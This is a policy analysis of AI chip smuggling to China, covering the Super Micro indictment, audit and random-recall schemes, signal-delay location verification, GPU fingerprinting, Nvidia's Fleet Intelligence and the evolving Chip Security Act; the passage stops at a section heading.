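On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, each faced one count of conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

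Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025.

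As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases to make Company-1 appear to have enough data center space for its purchases.

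Prosecutors say the group set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, for auditors to see at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. Some of the dummies were in a warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, and the group used them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the inspection. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved the stickers to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. During the visit, according to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from the warehouse's local law firm.

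It's less clear that the deception fooled the government's inspector. The Justice Department wrote only that the dummies were part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection, and it announced charges about three months later. The case is stronger evidence that the company's own audits were ineffective, since the sales to Company-1 continued long enough to reach $2.5 billion.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*,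 2026). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the company had been deceived, and in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Super Micro had faced an earlier export-control case over sales to Iran, which ended in a guilty plea in 2006 (Gerut, 2026, in *Fortune*).

### What an inspector would have to do

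Prosecutors haven't published a count of the chips, but the dollar amount allows a rough estimate. If an eight-chip server of these types costs $300,000 to $500,000, then $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. An FBI official announcing the charges spoke of "hundreds of servers", but each would then have cost millions of dollars, so thousands of servers seems more likely.

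An inspector could have asked where that many chips were plugged in. Running 67,000 H100s takes almost 100 megawatts, and satellites can find a site that size. Company-1 instead had servers in boxes in rented warehouses. Some delay between delivery and installation is normal, but AI chips lose value quickly, so leaving a billion dollars' worth in storage calls for an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector can notice that a building couldn't hold the chips a company is supposed to have.

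They also recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against names submitted in advance, examine stickers for tampering and make sure the equipment works. Unlike a sticker, a powered-on chip can prove its identity cryptographically. These checks take more time and technical skill than counting boxes. Inspectors could check only a sample of the machines, but they would have to choose the sample themselves.

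Video inspection would spare BIS staff the travel, but it makes staging easier. Avellar and Grunewald worry about software that replaces a live camera feed with a synthetic one showing a full data center. They suggest using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage and placing each within view of another. They also suggest making unscripted requests during the call, such as asking someone to open a particular rack. These measures help establish that the video is live and comes from the right place, but they would not have exposed a real warehouse full of convincing dummies unless the auditor also asked someone to turn one on.

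### Recalling chips at random

Another option is a random-return scheme, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that the chip was genuine and send it back. If it arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate. The scheme is meant to show that chips are still in the country without sending an officer to every data center. It would also cover chips in storage, which can't respond to signals over a network.

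A small sample is very informative when a large share of the chips is missing:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of requests)

If a tenth of a company's chips have gone to China, 30 requests have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If nearly all have gone, as prosecutors allege of many of Company-1's servers, the first request or two would find one. Small leaks are much harder to catch. If 1% have gone, 30 requests would find one only about a quarter of the time, and BIS would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

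Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners could easily handle this because they already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. Thirty requests would therefore add moderate work, while 300 would be more than six times the usual number of replacements. The argument holds for catching wholesale diversion but not a leak of 1%.

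Avellar and Grunewald give no total cost, but the cost of lost computing time can be estimated. If removing a chip idles an eight-chip server for a week, the owner loses 1,344 chip-hours, worth about $2,700 at $2 an hour. A thousand returns a year would cost owners less than $3 million, and BIS could reduce that by lending replacement chips. The embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognize fake chips, which could easily cost more. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

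A smuggler could retrieve a chip within the 48-hour deadline if its Chinese customer cooperated, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. But the customer would have to keep interrupting its work and moving contraband across a border, which would become less practical as BIS asked for more chips.

The bigger obstacle is that BIS has no central registry of who owns which chip, and a complete one would have to cover resales by foreign companies. In 2023, Heim wanted a registry of large holders. It would be useful even without random returns, because officials could compare what different companies said about the same chip.

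### A customer with a Singapore address

Even if a chip stays with its declared owner, that owner may be a front set up to get around the license requirement that has covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-known example. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, summarizes New York Times reporting on how it became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Three weeks after the Commerce Department announced the 2023 rule, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly incorporated Singaporean entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centers, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained a commitment from China's Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and bought billions of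 dollars' worth of chips. Sellers shipped them without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. These possibly included Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US export restrictions. Aivres could buy the chips legally because the rules let Chinese-owned firms buy them inside the United States. Investigators are still examining whether Megaspeed sent chips to China or was a front for a Chinese company. But if the reports are right, Nvidia could not keep its chips from reaching a customer it had stopped supplying.

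Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

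In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and denied having believed at the time that Megaspeed was doing so. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government and industry needed to work together to stop it. This position fits how the law divides responsibility. It is also convenient for Nvidia, which knows more about its customers than BIS does and profits from selling to them. According to McGuire, senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received and got evasive answers.

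Part of the hearing concerned Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denied having believed she had such ties or having given her confidential information. In his opening remarks, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised the wider question of whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The inquiry has since turned to the government's role. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

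Nvidia now reportedly requires Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to be official partners to register with Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring system (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). That should make it harder for a partner to let chips go missing unnoticed, but a buyer that gets its chips through a reseller and doesn't care about partner status can ignore the requirement.

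### How many chips reached China

No one has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The best-known estimate, published by CNAS in 2025, is that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS based it on press reports and other indirect evidence. The top of the range is at least 20 times the bottom, so the estimate doesn't settle whether smuggling was a minor problem or a serious gap in the export controls. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own the equivalent of 1.12 million H100s, excluding smuggled chips.

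Figures for 2025 are partial. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. At $300,000 to $500,000 per server, that would be 16,000 to 27,000 chips. The $1 billion is a minimum based on deals that reporters could trace in one three-month period, so multiplying it by four would not give a reliable total for the year. It may also overlap with the $510 million in the Super Micro indictment.

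Individual cases at least show that large smuggling operations exist. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The total amount smuggled was still unknown in December 2026. McGuire called finding that figure the most important purpose of that month's hearings and wrote that Huang "could not, or would not" supply it.

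Such wide uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled is evidence that chips are hard to track. Nvidia and its manufacturers know fairly precisely how many chips they made. If officials could trace those chips to their current owners, they could estimate the smuggled share by subtraction, and researchers wouldn't need to rely on press reports.

### Caught, but late

Defenders of the present system can point out that prosecutors did notice smuggling on this scale. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the Super Micro case a major law enforcement success but also a warning about leaving enforcement to companies (*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026). Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" and said it doesn't service or support diverted systems (CRN's *Supermicro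 Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*).

There have been many other cases. Investigators in Texas seized more than $50 million worth of chips, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. Its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a Florida case. In October 2026, prosecutors accused a California man of sending $300 million worth of servers to China, Constantin reports.

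These cases are good evidence that smuggling at scale is risky. Moving thousands of servers takes brokers, warehouses, bank transfers and many messages, any of which can become evidence. Congress may increase the risk. A bill that passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. In the Super Micro case, compliance staff had suspicions early, so a reward for going directly to BIS might have helped more than another inspection. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment also gave new urgency to the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved a week later.

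The value of the prosecutions depends on the purpose of tracking chips. An arrest two years after a shipment still adds to the cost and delay that export controls are meant to cause, but a government trying to prevent a secret training run needs to know where the chips are now. The indictment came about ten months after the alleged $510 million in shipments. If one buyer had received all of those chips, it could have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in five to seven months, and the prosecution would have come too late to stop it. Nothing public suggests that anyone did this.

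The cases also show a gap in the argument that chips are easy to follow because they are physical. Compute is conspicuous mostly because of the bulky power and cooling equipment around it, which chips don't need while they are being shipped. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms. The whole $510 million batch would have weighed 130 to 220 tonnes and fit into one or two large cargo planes, but it would have needed about 20 megawatts once switched on.

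## Verifying a chip's location by signal delay

An AI server gives no sign of its location while it is in a crate. Once it is plugged in and connected to the internet, its chips can exchange messages with computers elsewhere, and the time those messages take depends partly on distance. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne worked out how to use this delay to check the location of exported chips. The underlying idea is older than the report, and companies already time messages to check that customers' data stays in a particular country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

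GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. They are also easy to fake. A more basic problem is that a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the regulator has to trust equipment the owner controls, whereas the regulator can measure signal delay itself.

### A challenge and a signed reply

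The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chip opens an encrypted connection to the server. The server sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature. Nvidia's recent AI chips already contain such keys, because cloud customers use them to confirm that a rented machine is genuine and running the right software.

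The signature establishes which chip replied, and the clock limits how far away it can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Every millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for another 100 kilometers of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply through fiber.

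Leaving an ordinary computer in Malaysia to relay the messages would not help a smuggler. Each challenge is different, so the computer can't store an answer in advance, and only the chip has the key to sign one. The message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is far away or that it has a poor connection. Brass and Aarne give measurements from Osaka that illustrate both cases. The round trip to a data center in Tokyo took about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts a chip there within 933 kilometers of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. The round trip to Shanghai took about 48.5 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 4,848 kilometers, more than three times the actual distance of about 1,400 kilometers. The slow reply is still useful for export controls, because it would give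 BIS a reason to ask where the chip was if its owner had registered it in Tokyo.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a prohibited country whenever the timing can't rule that out. Owners would then gain nothing by deliberately delaying signals, but honest owners would be penalized for bad connections.

### Why the estimate is loose

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometers between cities 7,500 kilometers apart. Some routes are so slow that the delay doesn't narrow down a chip's location at all. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 milliseconds corresponds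 to 35,600 kilometers, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart.

The chip also takes time to sign the challenge. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the distance limit grows by 200 kilometers. The server could subtract a typical signing time, but the limit would then hold only if no chip could sign faster than that.

Congestion varies from moment to moment, so repeated measurements help. An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 messages in a row and using the fastest reply. It also suggests having landmarks time signals to one another over known distances, to learn how far signals in that region usually travel in a given time. The operator would then draw a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below. The curve gives tighter estimates than the fiber formula, but they are based on how the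 network normally performs rather than on a physical limit.

A regulator could also set a stricter limit by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second. Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fiber, but nothing can exceed that speed. The limit for the Tokyo data center then grows from 933 to 1,400 kilometers, which includes part of northeastern China, so an honest chip in the data center fails the test. Brass and Aarne's experiments suggested that honest chips would fail often, perhaps more than half the time.

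Adding landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to Singapore in 5 milliseconds and to a second landmark in Penang, in northern Malaysia, in 4 milliseconds. It must be within 500 kilometers of Singapore and 400 kilometers of Penang. That area covers the middle of the Malay Peninsula and part of Sumatra, but not Singapore or Thailand. Extra landmarks also make it more likely that at least one has a direct route to the chip, and they reduce the damage if one is faulty or its operator is dishonest.

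*BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a timing method designed to tolerate some dishonest landmark servers, and reports locating internet addresses to within 100 kilometers over much of the area tested. Supporters of chip checks quote similar figures, about 50 miles in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* and 60 miles in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The BFT-PoLoc tests used ordinary internet connections and were mostly in the United States, which has dense networks and many places to put a server. Accuracy could be considerably worse in Southeast Asia, where much of the chip smuggling has taken place.

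The check needs to be more accurate where a chip's permitted location is close to a prohibited one. An error of 100 kilometers hardly matters in Singapore, which is far from China, but it matters a great deal in Gdansk, Poland, which is about 100 kilometers from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need the chip to sign and return its reply within one millisecond. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend a few landmarks each for regions such as South America and Western Europe, but one for every major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

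### The H100 prototype and the price

The method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud, which suggests that a government or chipmaker could rent landmark servers instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", and neither they nor Transformer give a measured accuracy. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can answer this kind of challenge over the internet, but it doesn't show how often honest data centers would fail the check or how well the check would work against an owner trying to cheat.

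Avellar and Grunewald estimated that developing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. Brass and Aarne had earlier thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips were outside prohibited countries, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 each, 36 landmarks would cost $900,000 in the first year alone, so the later estimate seems safer.

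Even $12.5 million a year is cheap for this industry, enough to buy only 25 to 42 eight-chip servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each. But the estimates cover only firmware and servers. Data centers would also have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls, and someone would have to investigate failures. If one check in a thousand failed by mistake, daily checks on 100,000 chips would produce 100 false alarms a day. The implementation plan should prevent many of these by flagging a chip only after a pattern of bad readings over hours or days, but a data center with a consistently poor connection would keep failing.

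There is less agreement about how long the work would take. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while some critics argue that major chip design changes normally take two to three years. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the AI safety organization Future of Life Institute, replied that the necessary key is already in Nvidia's chips. If Petrie is right, most of the work is software, and the longer estimate applies only to a version that needs new protective hardware.

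### Identifying a chip by its physical quirks

The signature is much weaker evidence of location if an owner can extract the private key, because another device in Malaysia could then use the key to answer the landmark while the real chip ran in China. A smuggler has physical access to the chip for as long as it lasts, and Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with that access.

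Their May 2026 study proposes identifying each chip by a physical fingerprint instead. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences even between chips of the same model, and a program can detect them. An AI chip contains many small processors that work in parallel. The program makes them race to repeatedly read a shared counter and add one to it, and it records the number each one reads. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so the full list of numbers works as a fingerprint.

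The program starts from a seed, a number that determines which threads take part in each round and how long each one waits, so different seeds give different fingerprints. If the fingerprint were always the same, the owner could record it and replay it from anywhere. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the stored one.

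Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud company. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs stood in for the manufacturer's records, and the other two for later checks. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test of 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

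Those are good results for a first attempt, but picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of millions. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to find out whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature. Registration could be slow too. A daily check for five years would use about 1,800 seeds, and at eight runs per seed the manufacturer would need nearly 12 hours to register each chip.

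The fingerprint's running time is probably the biggest obstacle to using it to measure location. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, more than the minimum round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the running time must be consistent and that the owner must not be able to shorten it. Until someone solves this, a fingerprint can help confirm which chip replied but can't establish that the chip is nearby.

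The alternative is to protect the key better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices with stronger physical protection, which would make their location claims more trustworthy. It also describes a more private version of the check, in which the device times the exchange itself and then confirms only that it is in a permitted area. The landmark would not need to know which device contacted it. This would suit a cloud company that didn't want a foreign government to know where its data centers are, but it requires the regulator to trust the device's clock and software as well as its key.

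### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location verification software. It had shown the software privately to customers but had not yet released it, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software used the chips' existing security features and timed their communication with Nvidia-run servers, a version of the method Brass and Aarne had proposed. Nvidia planned to publish the source code.

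The same program also monitors the condition of the machines, including power use, memory, errors and configuration, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Data center operators have commercial reasons to want that information, and Nvidia initially emphasized them. Its statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* mentioned "fleet health, integrity, and inventory" but not location. Reuters reported that the software could locate a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet location services. That would usually identify the country but not the building.

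The product, which Nvidia calls Fleet Intelligence, remained largely optional until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that "non-US Neocloud providers" would have to use it. (Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips.) This goes further than the condition Nvidia had reportedly set for official partners in Southeast Asia. The announcement came shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify in Congress. Bloomberg described it as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

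Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Even if all 100,000 were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, little more than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's ownership data. Nvidia did not break the number down by country. American data centers also have reasons to monitor their machines' health, so the share of these chips in places with a high risk of smuggling could be small, though the new requirement should increase that share.

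At least three parties can see some of the data. The customer uses it to manage its machines. Nvidia's servers measure the delays, which gives Nvidia the information it needs to estimate locations. BIS can see data through audits, because the tool lets customers verify "the identity and location of their products" for the agency. Nvidia has not described a live feed to the government, and in an audit officials would normally see the records only when they ask. The tool can locate a chip without revealing a customer's code or data.

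Many chips remain outside the requirement:

- Chips that American cloud companies operate, including those in foreign data centers.
- Chips that foreign companies buy for their own use and don't rent out.
- Chips from other manufacturers, such as AMD, Google and Huawei.
- Possibly older Nvidia chips. TechInformed reported in December 2025 that the location feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, while Nvidia was only exploring options for the earlier Hopper and Ampere chips. Hopper includes the H100 and H200.

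The fourth group may have shrunk since then, but it still matters because the older chips will stay useful for years. CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is for 2024, before Blackwell chips were widely available.

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that it could relax as easily as it introduced. The government's role is still small. BIS has named delay-based checks as one way for certain approved data center operators to show that their chips stayed in the right country, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Congress is considering a wider mandate in the Chip Security Act.

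### When no reply comes

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method therefore provides little information between export and installation and would not detect a diversion during shipping. A server could travel from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China without failing a check.

If Nvidia had required Company-1, the buyer in the alleged Super Micro scheme, to verify its servers with Fleet Intelligence, thousands of dummy servers could not have signed a challenge, no matter whose serial numbers they carried. But Company-1 claimed to be keeping its purchases in warehouses, and it could have said that was why they didn't respond. The check would have worked only with a deadline for switching chips on, or with a physical check, such as a random recall, for those still in storage.

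Officials also can't learn anything from a chip's failure to reply unless they know it should be replying. For that, they need a list of chips, owners and declared locations, and BIS has no such central registry. Nvidia could compile part of one from its sales and from customers who install the software. But if a server passed through resellers and no cloud company has registered it, nobody will notice that it is missing.

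Some honest owners can't reply either, because high-security data centers may keep their machines off the internet. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for the method. Those sites would need inspections or some other proof.

The method also requires trust in whoever controls the landmarks, since they can misreport measurements, and in whoever controls the firmware, since they can change how a chip answers. In Nvidia's system, Nvidia designs the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and earns money from the customers under suspicion. That may be acceptable for American export controls, since BIS can investigate and punish Nvidia. It would be much harder to accept in an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would want landmarks that the other could not secretly control.

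Owners with enough money and technical skill can also falsify the timing. Brass and Aarne expect the method to deter companies that are very afraid of being caught, and probably also those that would spend a fair amount on cheating but still want to hide it. A state that doesn't mind being discovered could get around it, though at some cost. They compare an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having because it stops most crude attempts.

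Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for the method seems generous, given that they list several ways to evade it. The rating is easier to defend for a network with the safeguards they recommend, namely many landmarks near the riskiest countries and a registry of where each chip should be. Neither the H100 demonstration nor Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia has described it, is such a network.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, so the remote access rule has to cover rented chips separately.

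### The dispute over back doors

China objected to location tracking before Nvidia had announced any. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news passage that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

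Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities* recounts that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", which argued that even a well-meant secret back door is a dangerous vulnerability. Nvidia repeated the denial when it confirmed the location software that December, and drew a distinction that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund often quotes: "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

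A location check measures how long a reply takes, and it doesn't require access to the owner's data or the ability to turn anything off. A program that customers knowingly install, and whose code they can read, is also not hidden. But the Chinese regulator had a basis for raising remote shutdown. Brass and Aarne's report discusses "region locking" as something regulators might add later. A region-locked chip would stop working or slow down if it couldn't verify its location. Nvidia has not announced such a feature, but a Chinese official who read the American proposals could still reasonably worry that a location check was the first step toward one.

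The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could make chips less secure. Any software that communicates with outside servers gives attackers another target. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that experts who spoke to Reuters thought chipmakers could add location checks without weakening security. Whether Nvidia's checks would weaken security depends a good deal on how the company writes and protects the software, so publishing the code would help outsiders judge.

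The November requirement weakens Nvidia's original defense. A cloud company in Malaysia may still install the program itself, but it can no longer leave it out and stay on good terms with its chip supplier. This makes the tool much more useful to the United States, because the companies it most needs to check are the ones most likely to refuse an optional check. The requirement also gives Huawei a selling point with customers who do not want to report their chips' locations to an American company.

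## The Chip Security Act and its path through Congress

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to make exporters use some method of checking whether their AI chips have ended up in China or another prohibited country. Unlike Nvidia's company policy, it would be legally binding and would cover other chip designers too. The first version was a location-tracking law, which is how supporters usually describe the bill, but later versions would let Commerce accept periodic audits instead.

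Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on May 15, 2025, as H.R. 3447. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-led it, and three members of each party joined them as original cosponsors. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate companion, S. 1705, according to FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

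### From built-in checks to a choice of methods

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require exporters to have covered chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which began to circulate in July 2025, changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and extended the deadline to a year. (An ANS, or "amendment in the nature of a substitute", replaces a bill's whole text.) The draft also added examples of acceptable mechanisms, the first of which was a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. The new wording could cover such audits even though they aren't built into the chip.

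The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version on March 26, 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main clauses and compares them with the original. Huizenga then adapted the bill for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated June 28.

| | Bill, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defense-bill amendment, June 2026 |
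|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement due after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Chips fitted with location verification | Location verification, by audit, certification, signal delay or another method | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion to a country of concern, by a choice of methods | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
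| What companies must report | Credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or undergone tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, and evidence of tampering | The same, if Commerce chooses to include the duty |
| First study of improvements due | One year | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds improvements appropriate | It must require them | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

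The June amendment lists these acceptable mechanisms:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable. The American company must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
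- Signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- Other methods, or combinations of methods, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a yearly attestation from Microsoft for a data center in Ireland but require signal-delay checks from a small cloud company in Malaysia. That would be a sensible way to match effort to risk. But Commerce could also accept audits everywhere, in which case the law would add little to the inspections BIS already makes.

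Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that an owner who knows the date can move or stage equipment. Prosecutors allege that the buyer in the Super Micro case did this with dummy servers. The wording still allows surprise audits, though, and Commerce could require them in its regulations.

### What counts as a covered chip

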